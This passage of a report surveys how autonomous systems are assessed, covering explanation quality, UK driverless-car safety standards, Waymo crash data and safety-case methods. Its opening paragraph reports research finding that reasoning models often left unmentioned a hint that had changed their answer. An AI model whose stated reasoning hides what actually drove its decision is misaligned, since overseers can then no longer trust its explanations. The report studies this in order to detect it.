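*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar experiment on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones,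 but the method can be used on other systems. It would detect a "why" function that meets the wording of Level 3 but leaves out what drove the decision.

Other checklists already cover whether explanations are true. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, proposes that an explanation should accurately reflect the application, including its errors, identify the inputs that mattered most, and be consistent across similar cases. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes making correctness part of the definition of an explanation. It also distinguishes the system that explains from the system being explained, as when a smart-home app tells someone why the coffee machine didn't work. An assessor should be especially careful when the two are separate, because the app may have very little information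 about the machine.

### Whether the explanation helps

A true explanation can still leave people confused or too trusting. *IEEE P7001* acknowledges this risk and cites *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020), which studied two popular tools for explaining machine-learning models. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use the tools on a dataset with planted problems, then surveyed 197 data scientists. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The tools were made for data scientists, so there is little reason to expect hospital cleaners or parents to do better with explanations of similar complexity.

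People who understand a model are not necessarily better at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated flat prices with the help of a model. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it had made a large error, apparently because of information overload. An assessor who tested only whether users could predict the model's output would have counted this transparency as a success.

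Language models raise the same concern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. On this evidence, sources that users can check may help them more than a fluent explanation.

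Explanations can either increase or reduce over-trust in AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind agreement when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easier to check. People seem to use an explanation when checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves. If so, a care robot should support its answers with something its owner can see, such as an empty pill box, rather than a confidence score.

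These results come from studies that used screens rather than robots, and most of the participants had little at stake. Even so, they make it hard to defend a test that only checks whether an explanation function exists. *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023), a study of robot behaviour, went further and asked participants how well they understood why the robot had moved as it did and what it would do next. But people who misread an explanation may still feel that they understand it, as many of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did.

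A better test would score what people can do. For the hospital cleaning robot, an assessor could show staff twenty recordings, stop each one just before the robot moves, and ask what it will do. A few should show the robot malfunctioning, to check whether staff notice. This would take more work than inspecting a manual, and someone would have to choose a pass mark, but the test would still give the yes or no answer that the drafters wanted from every level.

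### Privacy and security

Transparency can expose people other than the maker. *IEEE P7001* notes that some of RoboTED's explanations could reveal personal information about the child who owns it. For instance, if a visitor asked the bear why it had started singing, a truthful answer might be that the child had been crying after her parents argued. Many people would prefer a bear that did not disclose this, even if its transparency rating were lower as a result.

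Data recorders create a similar conflict. RoboTED's log makes accidents easier to investigate, but it is also another store of data that hackers could steal from a child's bedroom. The hospital cleaning robot's specification excludes personal data from the log. Yet the levels for investigators are cumulative, so Level 3 includes the Level 1 device that records the robot's surroundings for playback, and in a hospital corridor those surroundings include patients. The company could perhaps satisfy both demands by recording distances and outlines instead of video, though an investigator might then be unable to tell a patient from a visitor.

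Secrecy is often a first line of defence against attackers, and detailed explanations of a system's behaviour weaken it. For example, a security robot with a Level 4 function could tell a burglar what it would do if someone came in through the kitchen window. Makers could limit such questions to authorised users, and show source code to certifiers without publishing it. Separate ratings for each group make this easier, because a high rating for certifiers doesn't require the maker to tell the public anything.

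Some kinds of openness also improve security. In one of the standard's examples, an assessor verifies that a medical decision-support system encrypts patient data in storage and in transit, and that only listed providers can see it. The maker discloses how it protects the data without disclosing the data itself. The drafters recommend tying transparency ratings to established security standards and using an ethical risk assessment to decide how much to reveal. Hard cases still depend on judgement, and two careful assessors could disagree about how much a system should reveal.

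### Use of the standard

Anyone can read IEEE 7001 for free, but there is little public evidence that companies use it. One documented application is the experiment with human-shaped service robots mentioned earlier. In academic work, Winikoff and colleagues took the idea of a scoresheet from the standard, and Leue and colleagues cite it as a sign that explainability needs standards. This academic influence doesn't show how products on sale would score.

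A certificate from IEEE isn't necessarily a rating under IEEE 7001. The IEEE SA announcement *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents the standard as a complement to IEEE's work on ethics certification, which includes the CertifAIEd programme. But IEEE (2022) wrote separate transparency criteria for that programme, with up to three levels instead of five. A company could hold the CertifAIEd mark without publishing its IEEE 7001 ratings for the five groups.

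The drafters said they would judge their success by whether the standard was used on real systems and whether narrower standards were developed for fields such as vehicles or healthcare. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group. A standard for hospital robots could specify the log format, what the robot may record near patients, and which staff must be able to predict its next move. The general standard leaves these details open because it also has to cover teddy bears and loan software.

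## Setting the safety threshold and showing it is met

IEEE 7001 grades a system's transparency but doesn't specify which grade a given use needs. Similarly, none of the expert bodies' principles gives a figure for acceptable risk. A government that wants driverless cars on its roads has to decide how safe they must be before it can authorise them. Britain has consulted on this question several times, while the best evidence on how safe such cars are comes from a few American cities.

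### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reported on automated vehicles in January 2022. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists the three safety standards they considered for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver.

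The average-driver standard is the easiest to check, because crash statistics already cover drivers as a whole. It is also the weakest, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car could drive worse than most sober, attentive people and still pass. The no-fault standard, read literally, would fail a car for one blameworthy crash, and someone would have to decide who was to blame. The careful and competent standard falls between the two, but nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers.

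Everyone who answered the commissions' consultation agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise disagreed. The commissions therefore recommended that ministers choose and publish a standard. The government of the day proposed a standard of "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

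The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Act allows a higher standard than human driving, but the draft principles of June 2026 set the standard at "equivalent". The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would delay cars that could prevent injuries. The draft UN regulation on automated driving also refers to a competent and careful human driver.

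### The draft principles

Ministers must have particular regard to the draft Statement of Safety Principles when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must use it in a yearly assessment of self-driving vehicles already on the road.

| A self-driving vehicle should | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Speed limits, signs, markings and temporary restrictions |
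| 2. Keep control at all times | Smooth and stable driving, even in unexpected events |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Timely action that suits the context |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Safe margins |
| 5. Behave predictably | Clear signals to other road users |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | No disproportionate increase in risk to any group |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users | Consideration for those most at risk in a collision |
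| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | A safe response to their instructions |
| 9. Drive itself only within its design limits | A strategy for when it may exceed them |
| 10. Suit the territory where it operates | Comparisons with local drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding |

Some of the principles would be much easier for an assessor to check than others. An assessor could count breaches of a speed limit and trips outside the operational design domain, but "safe margins" would need a distance for each speed and road surface. Principle 7 asks vehicles to be "considerate". *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne's response to the consultation for their law firm, argues that this wording is weaker than the careful and competent standard it is meant to express. It also argues that vehicles should take active steps to minimise risk, rather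 than "seek to" minimise it as the draft says.

Other agencies have begun to define a careful and competent driver in more detail. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition, in which a careful and competent driver is one proficient enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. The advantage of this definition is that it describes real people, so an assessor could recruit twenty of them, test them and the car at the same junctions, and compare the results.

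An examiner may learn less from a driving test about a machine than about a person. When a learner handles a roundabout, the examiner can assume that the learner knows what a child is and that a child may chase a ball. Software that handles the same roundabout may lack this knowledge. Behavioural tests for autonomous cars therefore need to cover many situations that no human driving test includes, and much of that testing will have to happen in simulation.

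The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the standard is not yet final. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, published that autumn by the technology trade association techUK, supports the draft's main choices but asks for further guidance and for assessors to apply the principles flexibly. The department still had to analyse the responses at that point. Ministers plan to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The department expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of that year.

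### Why the draft has no number

Some people wanted ministers to set a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport rejected such targets because Britain has no large fleet of driverless cars, and small trials will not produce enough data for firm conclusions in the short to medium term. Risk also differs between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their collision records, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Finally, crash figures arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a car.

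These are good reasons to leave a number out of the authorisation test, but weaker reasons to leave it out of the yearly assessment, because the cars will have a record by then. The Act requires ministers to assess whether roads are safer than they would otherwise have been, which is hard to do without comparing rates. The draft also depends on the department's view that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. Only outcomes can confirm this, because a car could brake smoothly and signal clearly for a year and still have a rare fault that kills someone.

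The draft also leaves out explainability and resistance to cyberattack, which the Department for Transport thinks other parts of the regulations can handle better. In a companion summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, the department reports that 61% of those who answered agreed with its approach to the excluded principles and 26% disagreed. Most who disagreed wanted one or both of these topics included. They argued that people need to know why a car behaved as it did before they can trust it, and that oversight of safety decisions would otherwise suffer.

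The consultation paper names a document that sets out the government's approach to cyber security, but none for explainability. The omission is defensible in a test of behaviour, because a car can stop for a child without being able to explain why. But an assessor who sees a car slow down at a crossing can't tell whether it detected the pedestrian or always slows down there. Without some information about why the car slowed down, the assessor has to vary the scene and repeat the test until one possibility is ruled out.

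### How many miles are enough

If a regulator set a threshold and asked a company to show that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, the simplest demonstration would be to drive the cars a long way without killing anyone. A short calculation gives the distance required.

Let *r* be the true rate of deaths per mile and *m* the number of miles driven. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean *rm*, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rm*). A rate is usually considered implausibly high if it would have given less than a 5% chance of no deaths. Setting e^(−*rm*) = 0.05 gives *rm* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after *m* miles without a death is about 3/*m*.

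Such calculations often use a US road death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To get the upper bound down to that rate, the company needs 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even cars with half the human death rate would probably fail the zero-death test, because they would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of finishing with none.

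Even a clean record over that distance shows only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes far more miles. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a company whose cars had a death rate 20% below the human one would need about 11 billion miles to demonstrate it. In that many miles, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the safer cars about 96. A count of 96 typically varies by about 10 (its square root) through chance alone. The gap of 24 is about two and a half times that, which gives the company an 80% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence.

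Companies can gather evidence sooner by counting injury crashes, which are more common than deaths. Injury crashes happen often enough for a difference to show within a few million miles, especially if it is large. This method assumes that cars which cause fewer injuries also cause fewer deaths. That is plausible, but it could be false for a car that avoided minor collisions and occasionally failed to detect a lorry.

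### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has by far the most evidence of this kind. Its safety data page compares its crashes over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same five metropolitan areas. The counts below are rounded. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method to the counts. They treat the human rate as known, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark.

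| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

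The figures include crashes that were other people's fault. Injury crashes fell most when only one vehicle was involved (by 97%) and when vehicles collided at junctions (by 96%). They fell least, by 48%, when one vehicle ran into the back of another, which a robotaxi can do little to prevent when it is the vehicle in front.

The total distance is close to 275 million miles, but it doesn't complete the test described above. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. The count of three serious injuries and deaths is also uncertain. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. A few late reports could double the count, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

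Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) says that direct comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year. This is mostly wrong statistically, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller sample. Once the human sample exceeds a few hundred million miles, making it larger hardly changes the result. The objection is fair when applied to coverage, though, since data from five warm metropolitan areas can't show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

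Earlier studies found reductions of a similar size. Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles to January 2025. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Claims are a useful cross-check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

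### Who did the counting

Waymo has an obvious interest in the results. It produced most of these figures itself and supplied data for the Swiss Re study. But others can check Waymo's work, because it takes the crashes from reports that federal law requires, lets anyone download the data for free, and has published its methods in academic journals.

The most independent check is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study that found 68% fewer crashes. The institute is the research arm of American car insurers, who lose money if they misjudge the risk. Robotaxi companies report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the full paper, *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of several hundred incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe"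 for only 22% of the 736 crashes in their final sample, which covered several companies.

Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 and had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would report, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They still had to rely on Waymo for its cars' mileage, because only the company knows it.

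The paper also shows that a record with no deaths can be weak evidence of safety. The driverless cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. From the paper's figures for human drivers, one would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so an average human driver would have had roughly a one in three chance of having none either.

### Whether the human benchmark is fair

The choice of benchmark can change the result a good deal. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. The periods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from two adjustments Waymo makes. It weights the human figures towards the dense districts where its cars mostly drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. It also raises the human injury figures to account for crashes not reported to the police,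 which are 32% of injury crashes according to a federal estimate.

Both adjustments are reasonable, and both favour Waymo. Without the correction for unreported crashes, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. In San Francisco, the reduction is about 76% using the IIHS figures, compared with Waymo's 90%. But across all cities the two methods give nearly the same result, 81% and 82%. A regulator could reasonably accept that the reduction is large while treating the exact percentage as unsettled.

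Critics quoted by Infobae object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The insurance study partly addresses this objection, because Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo, emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes. Emergency braking alone would therefore explain only a small part of an 82% reduction.

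Another complication is that 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by a similar amount. This is a good reply because airbags inflate whether or not the car has passengers.

All these studies use the average driver as their benchmark, which is a larger problem for British ministers because they rejected that standard. Waymo has built a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road, and compares its software with that model in simulated conflicts. Waymo can't derive a crash rate from the model, because nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state. Still, careful and competent drivers would need an injury-crash rate below a fifth of the average to beat Waymo's record. That seems unlikely,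 because careless drivers also hit careful ones, but no one has measured careful drivers' crash rate.

### Other companies and new software

None of this evidence applies to other manufacturers. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes that might merit a police report involving driverless cars from Cruise, a Waymo rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023. They couldn't calculate a crash rate, because companies other than Waymo publish little or nothing about their mileage and no national rule requires them to report it. They recommend that regulators make every company report its miles by month and location. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

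Even within Waymo, evidence from earlier versions applies imperfectly to a new one. Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software and several generations of hardware, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. Strictly speaking, a new version starts with no record. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the fleet added 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, a new version running on every car would need more than sixteen months without a death to reach 275 million miles, and by then Waymo would probably have replaced it. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough before releasing it, and treats crash statistics as a later check.

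### Averages, groups and single acts

A driverless fleet can reduce the total number of injuries while making some people less safe. In a hypothetical city, for example, driverless cars might cut total road injuries from 1,000 to 500 a year but raise injuries to wheelchair users from 5 to 15 because the software is bad at recognising them.

People who answered the call for evidence pointed out that face recognition software has often failed on faces that aren't white, that sensors may miss small children, and that developers may not have tested their cars with people who use mobility aids or guide dogs. Of those who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. A few objected that the UN rules already covered the matter or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety. The department responded with Principle 6, but it rules out only a "disproportionate" increase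 in risk, so a small one might be acceptable.

Separate figures for each group are the obvious check, but they require a lot of data. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes. The 95% interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo's newer figures, with 9 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65, make it unlikely that the cars are much more dangerous. Neither study has separate figures for wheelchair users. Even with such figures, a rise from 5 expected injuries to 8 could easily be due to chance, so for small groups regulators will have to rely on tests of whether the car detects them.

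Averages also don't show whether a vehicle drove badly on a particular occasion. A person who has driven for thirty years without a crash can still be prosecuted for overtaking on a blind bend. American investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The 93% reduction for pedestrians doesn't establish whether that car was going too fast for the time and place.

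Some bad driving never appears in crash figures. In a July 2026 letter, the US road safety regulator told developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, including by blocking ambulances (Legal 500, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, 2026). If a patient dies because an ambulance arrived late, no crash database records the death. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that company dashboards of total figures can serve as public relations that plays down such cases.

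The usual reply is that single incidents are more misleading than averages. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that the technology should be judged on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video". Waymo also cites RAND modelling, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

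Adkins is right that one video can't show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, but a robotaxi's mistake, unlike a person's, may come from software that thousands of other cars are running. The argument about delay applies only when the choice is between releasing the cars and keeping them off the road. A company that finds its cars blocking ambulances can usually correct the fault while the fleet keeps driving, and a good average safety record doesn't justify leaving it uncorrected. The British draft allows for this, since the department expects that regulators could use the same principles to judge a single collision and decide on a penalty.

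## How a safety case is built and tested

A safety case, such as the one Waymo makes before it releases new software, holds only for a stated use in a stated setting. A delivery robot that is acceptably safe on a university campus may be dangerous on a busy high street and would need a separate case there.

Britain's nuclear industry first adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators were moving from detailed rules to general goals, since operators knew their plants best and rules tended to lag behind technology. Operators could choose how to meet the goals, but had to explain why their choices were good enough. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and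 the Clapham crash. High-rise housing is the latest sector to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

Safety cases suit autonomous systems because nobody knows how to write detailed rules that would make a learned pedestrian detector safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (2026) points out that autonomy also makes the safety argument harder, because the argument has to cover the unusual situations that a person used to handle. In aviation, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), NASA researchers considered safety cases the most suitable basis for certifying increasingly autonomous aircraft, while EASA's machine-learning guidance at the time didn't explicitly mention them. New UN rules require car manufacturers to submit a safety case.

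### A small argument for a delivery robot

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the safety researcher Tim Kelly set out in the 1990s. Rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold strategies for breaking a claim into smaller ones, and circles hold evidence. Rounded boxes give the context, and ovals state assumptions. A diamond under a claim means its argument is unfinished. The table shows a small invented example in words.

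| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot is acceptably safe when it delivers parcels on town-centre pavements |
| Context | Daylight, no snow or ice, a top speed of 6 km/h, and the council's definition of "acceptably safe" |
| Strategy | Deal with each hazard on the hazard list in turn |
| Sub-claim 1 | The robot stops before it hits a person in its path |
| Evidence for 1 | Detection tests on street scenes, and braking tests on wet and dry paving |
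| Sub-claim 2 | The robot enters the road only at crossings |
| Evidence for 2 | Logs of 500 supervised trips without a wrong entry |
| Sub-claim 3 | The robot leaves room for wheelchair users |
| Evidence for 3 | A trial with wheelchair users on the narrowest pavements |
| Assumption | People approach the robot at no more than 1.5 metres per second |

The strategy distinguishes a case from a folder of test reports because it lets a reader check whether the top claim must be true if all three sub-claims are. Here that holds only if the hazard list is complete, and none of the evidence concerns that. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) therefore want a case to contain both a risk argument, about how the maker controls each hazard, and a confidence argument, about why anyone should trust the risk argument. In GSN, a black square marks a point that needs such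 further support.

Sub-claim 1 also needs a number before an assessor can test it. Suppose the robot takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 6 km/h, or 1.67 metres per second, it travels 0.83 metres before braking and 0.69 metres while braking, and takes 1.33 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it covers another 2 metres in that time. The robot must therefore detect people at least 3.5 metres away, which its engineers might round up to 4. The requirement on the camera software could then be to detect 99% of people at 4 metres in all the lighting conditions the context allows. Whether 99% is enough depends on how many people the robot meets and whether another sensor would detect those the camera misses.

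### SACE: the whole system

Researchers at the University of York have turned this kind of reasoning into two published procedures. One of these, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings and divides the work into eight stages and 31 activities. The July 2026 version mainly revises the last stage. The examples below continue with the delivery robot.

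| Stage | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A model of the surroundings, and typical scenarios | Pavements outside a school at closing time |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | An analysis of the system's decisions and a list of dangerous situations | The robot takes a crouching child for a bollard |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Limits on operation that deal with those situations | Half speed near schools |
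| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements on the system and its parts | Stopping within 1.6 metres on wet paving |
| 5. Design | A design at each level of detail, with reasons | A camera and a separate distance sensor |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Ways the design could fail, and remedies | A dirty lens, which the robot detects and reports |
| 7. Operation outside the context | A way to recognise the limits, and a plan for keeping risk low beyond them | Snow begins, and the robot parks beside a wall |
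| 8. Verification | A test strategy and results | Simulation, track tests and supervised trips |

At the end of most stages, engineers also write part of the argument by filling in a GSN template. The top of the SACE argument has separate branches for safety inside and outside the operating context. If a delivery robot is not meant for use in snow, its maker still has to show what happens when snow falls halfway through a delivery.

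SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so the hard choices about acceptable risk are made elsewhere. It covers only work done before release, and only one system at a time. A safety case would need a further argument to cover two robots that meet on a narrow pavement and each wait for the other.

### AMLAS: the learned component

SACE passes requirements down to the parts of the system, and AMLAS covers the parts that use machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages.

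| Stage | Work | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system requirements the component must meet | A list of those requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements on the model | Performance and robustness requirements, and checks that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification |
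| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The model, a log of decisions and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data its developers haven't seen, or prove properties mathematically | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test the complete system | Integration test results and a log of expected errors |

In the guidance's main example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify people on or near the crossing. The model produces only bounding boxes and scores, so engineers have to turn "identify" into measurable requirements for those outputs. These include detecting a person with at least 93% accuracy and placing them within five pixels of their true position, in any pose and across a defined range of lighting.

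A single accuracy figure can hide dangerous errors. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 only slows the car, but misreading it as 70 could kill someone. The data can also miss rare combinations of conditions. A sign-reading system with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction has 16,856 combinations to cover. If the team finds that it has no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, it has to collect some or justify the gap.

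The rest of the system can make up for some of the model's errors. For example, a detector might be right in 80% of images, and the car might go by the majority over five frames. If the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent. A detector that misses a person in a dark coat will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later, so the maker needs to measure accuracy over whole sequences of frames.

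### A complete case in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) report what they believe was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people outside York. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. Even for this simple domain, the safety case needed 34 separate items, from requirements to test logs.

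A hazard workshop found that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian or brake for something harmless, which the researchers call ghost braking. To prevent ghost braking, they added a filter that rejects images unlike the training data. The table gives results from the independent verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
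| Missed people per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone failed the limit on false detections. Adding the filter corrected this, but the system then missed about 18 times as many people at close range. Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete system met every requirement, but an assessor should question the last row. The requirement was first written as success in 99% of sequences, which allows 1% to fail, while the results use a limit of 3%. The system failed in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets only the looser limit. One of the figures may be a misprint, and if the 1% limit is the correct one, the system did not meet every requirement.

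Over all distances, the filter caused 2,762 extra misses, and 2,546 of them involved male pedestrians. The only man in the verification data was a construction worker. The three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the filter probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar. On a real road, the system would have been worst at recognising construction workers, who are the people most likely to be standing in the carriageway.

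The researchers also ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all of them, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car struck them at almost its full 16 metres per second. SMIRK still met the system requirement, which was to brake when a collision was imminent. Under that requirement alone, the crash counts as a success, so the safety case needs a separate argument that the remaining collisions are acceptable.

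### Joining the arguments

The BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") connects the two York procedures. Its top level is an ethical argument that uses a pattern called PRAISE. The second level contains one or more system arguments in the style of SACE, and the third contains arguments about individual models. The third level uses AMLAS for models with a specific purpose and a less mature kind of argument for general-purpose models. This structure is meant to let a reader trace any technical figure up to the harm it helps to prevent.

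One of Habli and colleagues' examples is a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can cause serious harm. The first model recommended a large change, more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a training penalty for increases or decreases above that limit, proportional to the excess. After retraining, the rate fell to 8%.

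This clearly links a clinical hazard to a term in an equation, but 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate. The system argument must include a reason why this is tolerable, perhaps that a doctor reviews each recommendation. That reason would need to be supported by evidence that doctors notice the bad recommendations.

### What the vehicle standards add

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor wire. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. Higher ratings bring stricter development rules. According to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), the standard makes a safety case mandatory. Removing the driver changes the hazard ratings. SMIRK's developers rated a missed pedestrian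 as highly controllable because the driver could still brake, but a driverless car could not be given that rating on the same basis.

A car can also be dangerous even if nothing is broken, for example when low sun blinds a working camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases and foreseeable misuse. Engineers first test the dangerous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to encounter those that remain. If the residual risk is too high, they change the design and repeat the process. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, which need a separate security argument.

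UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), covers the whole safety case. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) note in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* that it requires a case for the system's entire life cycle. The standard gives assessors criteria for judging whether the case is acceptable, including whether the company has a sound safety culture. Loba and colleagues point out that it doesn't tell engineers how to construct the argument. A company might therefore use SACE and AMLAS to write a case and UL 4600 to look for gaps in it.

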